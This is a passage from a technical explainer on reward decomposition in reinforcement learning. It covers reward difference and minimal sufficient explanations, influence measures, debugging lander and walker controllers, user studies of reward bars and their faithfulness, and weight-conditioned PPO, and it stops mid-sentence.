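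A more recent method keeps HRA's name but drops its troublesome rule. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each reward term its own branch of the value network and trains robots with PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each branch produces an advantage, which measures how much better than expected an action turned out for that term. The method computes a policy update from each advantage and adds the updates together, while a language model helps to adjust the weights during training. PPO's value estimates describe the current policy, so the estimates for all the terms assume the same future behaviour and attractors don't arise. But PPO also relies on the rewards that the robot has just collected, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that in methods which learn this way, the critic's component values have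 a weaker connection to the policy's decisions.

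## Explaining and debugging decisions from component values

Component values explain a decision most clearly when we compare two actions in the same state. Suppose a self-driving car approaches debris in its lane. It can stay in the lane and drive over the debris, or swerve into a slower lane. All the weights are 1, and the critic predicts these future totals:

| | Crash | Comfort | Progress | Fuel | Total |
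|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −2 | −1 | 40 | −5 | 32 |
| Stay in lane | −7 | −4 | 46 | −4 | 31 |
| Difference | +5 | +3 | −6 | −1 | +1 |

The car swerves because swerving has the higher total. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last row a *reward difference explanation* (RDX). For each term c, it gives the gap between the two actions' weighted component values:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = w_c\,\big[Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)\big]$$

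The gaps add up to the difference between the two actions' totals, which is 1 point here. Only the gaps affect the choice, so progress counts against swerving even though it has by far the largest value for both actions.

### Which reasons are enough

An RDX is hard to read when the reward has a dozen terms, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX). It keeps only the terms needed to justify the choice, divided into a set of gains (MSX⁺) and a set of losses (MSX⁻).

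To find MSX⁺, first add up everything the chosen action loses:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

Swerving loses 6 on progress and 1 on fuel, so d = 7. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of gains that outweighs these losses:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c > d$$

The crash gain of 5 does not exceed d, but the crash and comfort gains together make 8, which does, so MSX⁺ contains both. A program can find the set quickly by adding gains from the largest down until the sum exceeds d.

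MSX⁻ explains why every gain in MSX⁺ is necessary. Leave out the smallest of those gains and add up the rest:

$$v = \sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c$$

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c > v$$

Without comfort, v = 8 − 3 = 5. The lost progress alone is 6, which exceeds v, so MSX⁻ contains only progress. The car swerves because the lower crash risk and smoother ride together outweigh the lost progress, which neither would do alone. Fuel is not needed in the explanation.

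If the chosen action is better on every term, there are no losses to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both sets as empty. (Strictly, the formula would keep one gain, because the sum has to exceed zero.)

An MSX doesn't show how close the decision was. The car in the example would stay in its lane if the critic's estimate of the crash gain were more than 1 point lower. A small change in a prediction can also change which components are in the set. MSX⁺ includes comfort when the crash gain is 6.9, but not when it is 7.1. It therefore makes sense to show the total gap alongside the MSX.

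Removing a term is another way to test whether the choice depends on it. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component value by an adjustable number before the controller picks an action. A 1 leaves the component unchanged and a 0 removes it. In the swerving car example, removing comfort changes the advantage of swerving from 1 to −2, so the car stays in its lane. However, if the designer removes a component only after training, the remaining values still describe a car that follows its old policy from the next step on.

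### Influence when actions are continuous

An RDX needs a second action for comparison, and a robot with continuous motor commands has no obvious one. MacGlashan and colleagues propose measuring the *influence* of each reward term, which is how far the controller's chosen action would move if the term were removed. This doesn't require anyone to choose an alternative action.

Their starting point compares two optimal policies, one for the full reward and one for the reward without term i:

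$$I_i^*(s) = \big\lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \big\rVert$$

The double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between two actions. Computing this would require a separate training run for every term, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. First, they keep the current policy's component values and look only at the next action. They measure the distance between the best action for the full value Q and the best action for the value without term i:

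$$Q_{\neg i}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

Second, they replace the search for the best action with one small step uphill from the action ā that the controller currently chooses. The step is λ∇Q, where λ is the step size and the gradient ∇Q gives the direction and rate at which the value rises fastest as the action changes. The difference between the two steps is

$$I_i(s) = \big\lVert (\bar a + \lambda\nabla Q) - (\bar a + \lambda\nabla Q_{\neg i}) \big\rVert = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla Q - \nabla Q_{\neg i} \big\rVert$$

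The two value functions differ only by the missing term, w_iQ_i, so this reduces to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert w_i \nabla Q_i(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

A term's practical influence is therefore the step size times the length of its weighted gradient. The other terms affect this influence only by helping determine which action the controller chooses. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each term's influence by the sum of all the terms' influences to get its *fractional influence*.

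Suppose a robot chooses a motor setting a between 0 and 1, and the total value of each setting is the sum of three components. Progress is 10 − (a − 1)², energy is −3a², and a bonus for staying upright is 200 at every setting. The total is highest at a = 0.25.

| Component | Value at a = 0.25 | Slope at a = 0.25 | Fractional influence | Change in best setting if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 9.44 | +1.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
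| Energy | −0.19 | −1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Upright bonus | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The upright bonus makes up almost the whole total reward, but it doesn't influence the robot's behaviour because the robot receives the bonus whatever it does. The progress and energy terms both strongly influence the motor setting, even though their slopes cancel. Removing either term would change the setting.

The last two columns differ because removing energy would move the best setting three times as far as removing progress, but the two terms have equal influence. At the peak of the total, the weighted gradients must add up to zero, so when there are only two terms, their influence is always equal. Halving the energy weight would move the best setting to 0.4 but leave each share at 50 per cent. With more terms, none can have more than half the influence at the peak, because the others have to cancel its gradient.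 A share above half usually means that the controller hasn't reached the peak or that its action is at the edge of the permitted range, such as full throttle.

MacGlashan and colleagues say that one component in an illustration has low influence because another outweighs it. This explanation fits their original definition, which compares best actions, but not the formula they use in practice. By that formula, a component has low influence only if its own weighted value changes little near the chosen action.

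### What the lander's values revealed

Juozapaitis and colleagues built software that displays a controller's component values, along with the RDX and MSX, at any point in a recorded episode. In Lunar Lander, they were surprised that the shaping terms almost entirely determined the choices of the controllers that landed well. In one state close to the pad, the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of velocity and distance from the pad, although they had expected the crash penalty to matter most.

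They conclude that a designer should know about this, since the aim is to land and the shaping terms are only there to help. But a small gap on the crash term does not prove that the controller ignores crashes. An RDX compares two actions on the assumption that the controller follows its usual policy afterwards, and a controller that lands well can often recover from one step without the engine. Its crash value is then nearly the same for both actions, even if the crash penalty was essential during training. Retraining the controller without the crash penalty would settle the question, much as Fu and colleagues retrained their four-legged robot without the energy term.

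Influence follows a similar pattern. MacGlashan and colleagues averaged fractional influence over ten training runs of Lunar Lander. The crash term's share started high and later fell, while the landing bonus had little influence in the earliest phase. Position, angle and velocity kept large shares throughout, and several other terms never had much influence. The researchers suggest that the controller may rely too heavily on shaping, and that the terms with little influence may be unnecessary or need more attention.

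A term's low average influence is weak evidence for deleting it, though, because the term may matter only at rare moments. In one run of the harder Bipedal Walker, forward progress had more influence than the fall penalty at almost every step, but the fall penalty had more influence at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit. At the second, it met an obstacle it couldn't pass and stood still, because the critic assigned a higher value to standing than to falling. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the robot may need more exploration during training if the obstacle is passable.

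The component values also show why HRA, the method that looks ahead to a different best action for each term, failed to land. In a state shortly before a crash, the RDX showed that its controller did nothing instead of firing the main engine because it predicted lower penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Ending the episode quickly avoided those penalties.

HRA's critic also predicted very large positive totals for terms that were supposed to be pure penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the network's parameters. Adam adapts the size of its updates, which can push some estimates slightly above zero early in training. The critic then uses these estimates in its own targets, so the error can grow. The paper's example of a pure penalty is velocity, but in the standard lander that term is positive whenever the craft slows down, so a positive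 value would not be an error there. The paper's modified version may differ. Engine fuel is a clearer example because no action earns a positive fuel reward.

### Three repairs

The sum of a lander's component values can be positive or negative, so a designer learns little from its sign. Individual components are easier to check, since the designer may know a term's sign in advance. The designer can also compare a term's predicted total with what the controller collected. MacGlashan and colleagues used such checks, together with influence, to find and repair three problems in controllers trained with SAC-D, their method in which the critic has one output per term.

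The first problem was a missing input. Near the end of a successful landing, the lander's component values all became flat. This was correct for most terms, but the true value of the landing bonus was still rising. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the lander's sensor readings don't change during that time, so the critic had no input showing whether the bonus was one step away or thirty.

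To fix this, MacGlashan and colleagues added a clock input, equal to the number of steps since all the craft's speeds fell below 0.001, divided by 40. To measure its effect, they recorded 2,000 episodes from a controller trained without the clock, then trained two new value networks on these recordings, one with the clock and one without. They tested both networks on the last 25 steps of 200 further landings.

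| | Typical prediction error | Correlation with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clock | 5.61 points | 0.521 |
| With the clock | 1.05 points | 0.996 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 points is worth 78 when it is 25 steps away, so its value rises by 22 points over those steps. A network that predicted the average throughout would have a typical error of about 6 points, which is close to the error without the clock. Adding the clock removed almost all of the error, but both networks evaluated the same recorded behaviour, so the test doesn't show whether the clock helps a controller land better.

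The second problem was an impossible sign. The crash term is never positive, so its predicted total can't be positive either, yet the predictions moved back and forth around zero once the lander had learned to land. MacGlashan and colleagues limited the critic's target for this term:

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

They also added a training penalty for any positive prediction, and applied similar limits to the landing bonus and both fuel terms. The crash predictions then stayed negative. The policy performed no better, so the only benefit here was that the values became easier to interpret. For the published comparison, the researchers had cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, which made the wrong signs more pronounced.

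The third problem did affect behaviour. In the harder Bipedal Walker, an untrained robot is far more likely to fall over than to walk forward, so it can learn to stand still. Early in training, both the predicted and actual totals for forward progress were close to zero, and the fall penalty had much more influence than progress. As the robot improved, progress became more influential than the penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was limiting exploration.

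The weight on the fall penalty started at 0.01 and was raised gradually to 1. Separate component values make such a schedule easier to use, because a change in weight alone doesn't require the critic to relearn its estimates.

Over ten runs, the schedule significantly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 training steps, which is evidence that the diagnosis was right. The fall penalty also had less influence early on, but that isn't evidence by itself because the formula for influence includes the weight. If the gradient stays the same, lowering the weight to a hundredth lowers the influence to a hundredth. The gain in progress shows faster early learning rather than a better final controller, since SAC-D eventually learned good policies for both tasks without any of these repairs.

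The paper's description of the schedule is a better guide for repeating the experiment than its printed formula. According to the description, the weight comes close to 1 after about a million training steps. With the constants given, the formula starts at 0.000004 instead of 0.01 and reaches 0.99 after only about 6,700 steps.

### Uses in networks, driving and robots

Most of these checks require reward terms that are already separate. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to separate them. The model reads the reward function's code, identifies its parts and rewrites the code to return each one. A designer can confirm that the parts add up to the original reward on recorded steps, although this doesn't show whether the division is sensible.

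*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component value further by time, as Towers and colleagues had suggested. For the swerving car, this could show whether the 6 points of lost progress come from the next few seconds in the slower lane or from missing a green light a minute later.

A study of a simulated 5G network shows how easily these measures can mislead. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) trained three controllers to set the data rates for augmented reality, virtual reality and cloud gaming. The reward had terms for low delay, successful packet delivery and a high data rate. Packet delivery had the largest component value in all but one of the cases compared, and the researchers concluded that it was generally the most important term.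 But a large value doesn't make a term decisive, as the robot's upright bonus showed. If nearly all packets arrive at every data rate, the delivery term is high for every action and has little effect on the choice.

The researchers also adapted the RDX to actions that form a scale. Their version compares the chosen rate with the average of all higher rates, or of all lower ones. Every gap was positive, which they took to mean that the controllers estimated a higher value for the chosen rate on every term. But the printed formula can't produce a negative gap, because it subtracts the average from each term's highest value instead of from its value at the chosen rate.

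Suppose a low rate is worth 9 points for delay and 2 for data rate, and a high rate is worth 5 and 7. The controller picks the high rate because its total is 12 rather than 11, and gives up 4 points on delay. The formula compares the alternatives with 9, the higher of the two delay values, so this loss never appears. The same kind of error occurs in HRA. Despite such problems, the field has adopted the underlying method, and the survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes both RDX and MSX among its methods for explaining controllers.

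In driving, an RDX can show that penalties count against an action, but not where in training the controller learned to avoid it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traced such preferences back to single training events. Its simulated car stored its values in a table and logged every update, so replaying the log without a particular event gave the exact values the car would have learned.

In one state, the car braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, with an advantage of 6.14 points. The replay linked this choice to training episode 435, when accelerating straight ahead had taken the car off the road.

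| Version of the log | Advantage of braking and steering left |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Event kept, but without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Event left out | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 points that this event added. Most of the remaining 1.97 probably comes from all the later rewards the car lost when the episode ended. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 such decisions, each shortly before the failure of a car trained without the bad events or without their penalties. In 46 of them, changing a small group of events made the original controller choose the failing car's action, and in 25, changing a single event was enough.

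Two things limit this result. The original controller reached these states on its own drives in only 38 of 140 cases. The replay is also exact only because each update changes one entry in a table. An update to a neural network changes its predictions for many states at once, so the effect of one event is much harder to isolate.

Research on robots has used separate values mainly to improve training. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training on real robots, gives each reward term its own value estimate and feeds it only the parts of the action that affect that term. For instance, the estimate for reaching a location receives the commands that move the robot's base but not those that move its arm, which keeps it from learning accidental correlations with arm movements. Anyone using the estimate's slopes to measure influence would also avoid wrongly attributing influence to the arm commands, since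 the estimate doesn't receive them.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, used a separate value output for each reward term to find which terms conflict. They computed a policy change from each term and counted two terms as conflicting when their changes pointed in partly opposite directions. Their method, GCR-PPO, also distinguishes task terms, such as reaching a target speed, from terms that keep the movement realistic, such as a penalty on motor torque. If the torque penalty conflicts with a task term, GCR-PPO removes the part of the penalty's change that opposes the task.

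For example, suppose the task term would change two of the policy's parameters by (2, 0) and the torque term would change them by (−1, 1). Adding these changes gives (1, 1). GCR-PPO reduces the torque term's change to (0, 1), so the total is (2, 1) and the task term keeps its full effect.

On 13 simulated robot tasks, GCR-PPO scored 4.6 per cent higher on average than ordinary PPO, and the gain was larger on tasks with more conflict between objectives (a rank correlation of 0.74). The two methods performed about equally on a quadcopter, which had little conflict. When Munn and colleagues added terms for running style to a humanoid, ordinary PPO typically learned only to run, while GCR-PPO found a fast gait with long strides and a low body. But GCR-PPO no longer follows the designer's weights exactly. If the torque penalty directly opposes the task, GCR-PPO completely removes the penalty's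 effect on the policy update, however large the penalty's weight.

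## What people learn from decomposed rewards, and what the decomposition hides

The researchers who used component values to repair the lander and the walking robot were experts on those controllers. Two user studies tested whether people with no AI training can also learn from component values. Both studies displayed the values as *reward bars*, a chart with one bar for each reward term.

### Describing and predicting a game-playing controller

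Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which the controller must attack one of four targets at each decision. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to itself or to friendly units. On the first map, it earns 21 points for damaging an enemy and 100 for destroying it. Six neural networks each predicted the future total of one reward term, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly forts.

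The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None of them studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, although 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Everyone saw the game and the score. One group also saw reward bars, a second saw *saliency maps*, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. The researchers made these maps by altering a property of an object, such as whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measuring how much the predicted value changed.

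Each participant worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. They predicted which target the controller would attack, then saw its choice and the explanation. At the end they wrote a description of how the controller made its decisions, which the researchers graded.

The group that saw both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005, the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had no effect). The groups that saw only one display did not. When the researchers compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .0858). One of the two groups that saw bars also saw the maps, so the result for bars doesn't show that they are enough by themselves.

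People who saw different displays also noticed different things:

| Point in the description | People who mentioned it | Display most of them saw |
|---|---|---|
| The controller maximises its score | 46 | Bars (36 people) |
| It takes future rewards into account | 13 | Bars (9) |
| It expects penalties that it won't receive | 8 | Bars (8) |
| It acts differently when close to death | 15 | Saliency maps (10) |

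The third row is the most interesting. The trained controller seemed to attack a friendly unit only when it had no other option, yet its bars often showed a large penalty for harming friends even when the target was an enemy. About half of the participants saw bars, so if bars made no difference, the chance that all eight people would come from that half is about 1 in 256. But the researchers chose these four points from the 18 they had looked for, which makes a striking result in one of them more likely to occur by chance.

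The bars helped much less with predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session, whichever display people saw. At the tenth decision, everyone who had only bars was wrong. Some expected an attack on the fort with the lowest health, but the controller's own health mattered most, and the bars don't show which inputs matter. Participants also had to predict each decision before seeing its explanation, so the bars could help only if people applied what they had learned from earlier decisions.

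More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the research, concluded that showing both displays together placed a disproportionately high mental load on people.

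### Identifying what a controller prioritises

Septon and colleagues set a narrower task. Participants had to say which of two rewards a controller prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. One study used the three Pac-Man controllers with different weights, and the other used four simulated cars on a highway:

| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Driving in the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
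| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every car also lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the episode. After screening, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in the Pac-Man study, all recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed in whether people saw bars and in how the situations they saw were chosen. Two groups saw situations sampled at random from recordings. The other two saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects moments when the choice of action greatly affects the predicted total.

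Bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, for both randomly chosen and selected situations. The p-values were .014 for random situations and .018 for selected ones in the driving study, and below .001 for both in Pac-Man. Both studies compared still images with bars to short videos without them, so they did not isolate the effect of the bars.

Selected situations helped less. Among people without bars, they improved accuracy in Pac-Man but not in driving. Among people with bars, they made no significant difference overall in either study. Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination may still help when two preferences are close, as with Fast and Furious:

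| Share of correct answers, Fast and Furious | Random situations | Selected situations |
|---|---|---|
| Video, no bars | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Bars | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two groups with bars, 0.34–0.54 and 0.41–0.69, overlap a lot, so the gain from selecting situations could be due to chance. The gain from bars is clearer. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so people without bars tended to misread this car.

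For the Pac-Man controller that pursued ghosts, bars barely improved accuracy when people saw selected situations (0.31 correct with bars, 0.30 without), and no group did better than guessing.

The driving study is the better evidence for bars because the correct answers came from the rewards the researchers had set. In the Pac-Man study, they decided the correct answers partly from the controllers' Q-values, the same numbers the bars displayed. A participant who picked the tallest bar could therefore get the answer right without learning anything about how the controller behaved.

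A follow-up, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), added videos of what would have happened if a car had taken its second-best action. The program returned to the moment of the choice, forced the car to take that action, and let it drive by its usual policy for seven more steps. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one kind of explanation, while the 49 people in the second saw three.

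| Share of correct answers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Videos of both actions | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and videos of both actions | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could explain part of the gain there, but the first study doesn't have this problem. Adding a second display clearly helped in these studies, unlike in the strategy game. One likely reason is that the videos showed people the driving that the numbers described, while a saliency map gives them another abstract picture to interpret.

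### Why people's own ratings are a poor test

In Septon and colleagues' driving study, people who saw the bars were more accurate but no more confident or satisfied. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in the three groups with bars or selected situations, and 4.93 in the group with neither. Amitai and colleagues found no significant differences in confidence or satisfaction. In their second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combined explanation last, even though it led to the most correct answers.

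Newer research suggests the same. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man controller was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

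| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The description of the next action hardly helped people, but they rated it almost as highly as the video. When they were very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time.

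None of the four explanations split the reward by objective, so this study isn't a direct test of reward bars. The predicted rewards are the closest, since they split the same kind of total by time. People who saw them identified the goal of losing a life about half the time, but did little better than guessing on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so the sign alone was enough to identify it. Non-experts may therefore find the sign of a predicted reward easier to use than its size or timing.

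### Are the bars faithful?

Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars have an advantage over saliency maps, which are computed after training and may misrepresent the controller. They write that the component values shown in reward bars are learned during training and reflect the controller's true decision-making policy.

This claim has two parts. The first, that the bars show the numbers used to make the choice, is correct for the controllers in these studies, which choose the action with the highest total. The second, that each bar correctly predicts how much of a reward the controller will collect, depends on the update rule. Septon and colleagues used HRA, which estimates each term as if the controller would choose every later action to maximise that term alone. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains a walking robot, criticises HRA for this reason and instead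 evaluates every term under the robot's actual policy.

Suppose the Good Citizen always stays in the right-most lane, the discount factor is 0.9, and we ignore speed and crashes. HRA calculates the lane-change estimate as if the car would change lanes at every step after the current one, which would be worth 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 27 points.

| Term | What the car will collect | HRA's bar for staying in lane |
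|---|---|---|
| Right-most lane | 80 | 80 |
| Changing lanes | 0 | 27 |

A viewer would wrongly conclude that the car will change lanes often. If HRA learns its estimates exactly, each bar depends only on its own reward and on how the environment works. The lane-change bar would be 27 whether the right-most lane earned 8 points per step or 800, although the car might drive very differently in the two cases.

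These bars could still help people with the task in the driving study, which was to work out the sizes of the rewards. Under HRA, doubling a reward doubles its bar, so the heights are good clues. The study therefore shows that people can use bars to identify which rewards a designer made large, but not that they learned what the cars would do.

Septon and colleagues did check whether splitting the reward harmed the driving, and found that a car with separate estimates earned about as much reward as one with a single estimate. The cars therefore probably didn't get stuck as the robot at the junction did, but a car can drive well even when its individual bars are badly wrong. Amitai and colleagues describe the same architecture, so the objection probably applies to their bars too.

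The bars in Anderson and colleagues' game had a different fault. They came from SARSA, so they included harm from random actions that the trained controller no longer takes, as did the estimates of the robot beside the cliff. If each future decision had a 2.5 per cent chance of randomly hitting a friend, with a 100-point penalty per hit, these hits would lower the predicted total for friendly damage by up to 22.5 points at the game's discount factor of 0.9.

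Such a false prediction can also change behaviour. The controller predicts more of these imaginary penalties for actions that keep it running longer, so actions that shorten its life look better than they should. The participant who gave the best description noticed this and wrote that the controller placed a positive value on destroying itself. The bars were poor forecasts, but they correctly displayed the faulty numbers the controller was using. The study shows that some non-experts can find such a fault, which a single total would have hidden.

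### One reward can have many splits

Even exact component values depend on how the designer divided the reward. Take any quantity f that depends on the state and action, add it to one term and subtract it from another:

$$R_1' = R_1 + f, \qquad R_2' = R_2 - f$$

With both weights equal to 1, the sum is the same at every step, so every policy has the same total as before and the same policies are optimal. But the component values change. If F(s, a) is the expected discounted total of f, then

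$$Q_1' = Q_1 + F, \qquad Q_2' = Q_2 - F$$

In the example of the car and the debris, suppose the jolt from driving over the debris accounts for the 3 points that swerving gained on comfort, and the designer decides to count it as crash damage. The explanation changes, but the car doesn't:

| Difference between swerving and staying | Crash | Comfort | Progress | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
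| Jolt counted under comfort | +5 | +3 | −6 | −1 | +1 |
| Jolt counted under crash | +8 | 0 | −6 | −1 | +1 |

In the second row, the crash gain alone outweighs the losses, so comfort drops out of the minimal sufficient explanation.

Comparing two actions avoids one version of this problem. Suppose f is 1 point at every step of a task that never ends, and the discount factor is 0.99. Then 100 points move from one bar to the other for every action, but the gaps between actions stay the same. A person who sees bars only for the chosen action, as in the Pac-Man study, can't make this comparison.

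Moving f between terms leaves the policy unchanged only if the training method computes the total correctly. HRA adds up a separate maximum for each term, and moving f can change that sum and therefore how the controller acts.

Reward bars can be defended against the charge that they divide rewards arbitrarily, provided the viewer knows how each term is defined. A term for crashes, for example, has a written definition, and once the definitions are fixed, every policy has exactly one set of component values. This defence is weaker when someone splits the reward after training, as in *TalkToAgent*, where a language model chooses both the parts and their names.

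Extra criteria can narrow the choice of components. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier proposal that a controller should be able to obtain each component of the reward, and that it shouldn't collect the others when it pursues only one. But many sensible components fail the second criterion. For example, a robot that pursues only progress also avoids falls, because it can't advance while lying on the ground. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components make sense to them. This seems more suitable when the aim is to explain decisions.

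### What a component value leaves out

A component value is the critic's prediction, which can be wrong. A designer can check a single bar against measured returns, much as with the lander's predictions. To do this, the designer starts the controller from the same state, has it take the same action and then follow its usual policy, and averages the discounted total of that reward term over many runs. The method Amitai and colleagues used to make their videos could also do this for actions the controller rejected. Runs of seven steps would be far too short, though, because with a discount factor of 0.99 they contain only about 7 per cent of the long-run total from a steady reward.

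Predictions about rare events take the most runs to check. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100 points and the critic predicts −2, which means a 2 per cent chance of a crash if we ignore discounting. The result of a single run has a standard deviation of 14 points, so it would take about 800 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.5 points, barely enough to distinguish −2 from −1. Designers can run that many trials in a simulator, but not with real cars.

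Component values also describe only the policy trained under the current weights, as the example of the two gaits showed. So we can't tell from Fast and Furious's bars how the car would drive if speeding up earned 4 points instead of 8.

The bars also don't show how the critic computed its output. If a car's crash bar shows a large penalty, the critic may have reacted to debris on the road or to a harmless shadow. Anderson and colleagues addressed this by making a separate saliency map for each bar. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider saliency maps insufficient because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Changing one object at a time, as Anderson and colleagues also did, is a more direct test because it shows whether removing the debris changes the prediction.

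Septon and colleagues call reward decomposition an *intrinsic* explanation, meaning it is built into the controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines an explanation as intrinsic if a person can interpret the policy itself, for example because it is a set of rules. A neural network with several outputs doesn't meet that definition.

The gap is wider in actor-critic methods such as the one MacGlashan and colleagues used, because a separate network chooses the action. Suppose the actor sets the throttle to 0.6, but the critic's total is highest at 0.3. The bars then can't explain the choice, because another action has a higher estimated value. A designer can detect this by checking whether nearby actions have a higher total. If they don't, the bars support the action, although they don't show how the actor produced it.

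Finally, a reward term may be a poor measure of what the designer wanted, and decomposition can't reveal an objective that is missing from the reward. The Gran Turismo controller learned to bounce off walls to get round bends. An accurate bar for progress would have been high, and no bar would have shown the wall contact until the designers added a penalty for it.

But a critic can predict things that earn no reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* covers events as well as rewards, so a designer could ask how likely the car is to touch a wall in each of the next few seconds. The designer could also add wall contact as a reward term with a weight of zero. The critic would then learn to predict it, and the designer could see it next to progress without changing what the controller is trained to maximise. The designer still has to think of measuring wall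 contact, and watching the car drive may be the quickest way to discover that it matters.

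## Controllers that take the weights as an input

Component values describe only the policy already learned, so a designer who wants to see how a robot behaves under new weights has to train it again, which can take days. In *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), training a robot to imitate recorded movements took about five days. At that rate, trying ten sets of weights one after another would take about seven weeks. The robot has seven objectives, and there are 8,008 ways to choose seven weights that sum to 1 in steps of 0.1.

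A *weight-conditioned controller* takes the reward weights w as input along with the state s, so its policy is π(a|s, w). It needs only one training run, and the designer can change the weights afterwards and immediately see how the robot moves.

Taking the weights as an input is especially useful for real robots, because designers often can't know the right weights until they run the controller on hardware. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues note that smoothness typically needs much more weight on real hardware than in simulation. One robot may also need different weights for different movements.

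### Multi-objective PPO

Most recent robots of this kind use a version of PPO, the algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Its training loop works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw random weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. Keep them fixed until the episode ends.
2. Give the weights and the state to the actor, let it act, and record the reward vector at every step.
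3. Give the same weights and state to the critic, which predicts one future total V_i for each objective.
4. Estimate an advantage for each objective.
5. Multiply each advantage by its sampled weight and add them up.
6. Make actions with a positive total more likely and actions with a negative total less likely, for those weights. Move each of the critic's predictions towards the return that the robot actually earned on that objective.

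The simplest estimate of the advantage in step 4 looks one step ahead:

$$A_i = R_i + \gamma V_i(s', w) - V_i(s, w)$$

The algorithm averages estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead. The critic needs the weights too, because the same state leads to different futures under different weights. For example, a robot that is running fast will soon slow down if most of the weight is on energy.

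Suppose two simulated robots take the same long stride in the same state, with an advantage of 2 for speed and −3 for energy. One robot has weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for energy, so its combined advantage is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The other has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so its combined advantage is 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5. The update therefore makes long strides more likely when the speed weight is 0.8 and less likely when it is 0.3. After millions of such updates, one network can produce many gaits, depending on the weights it is given.

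PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is the combined advantage, the algorithm maximises the average of

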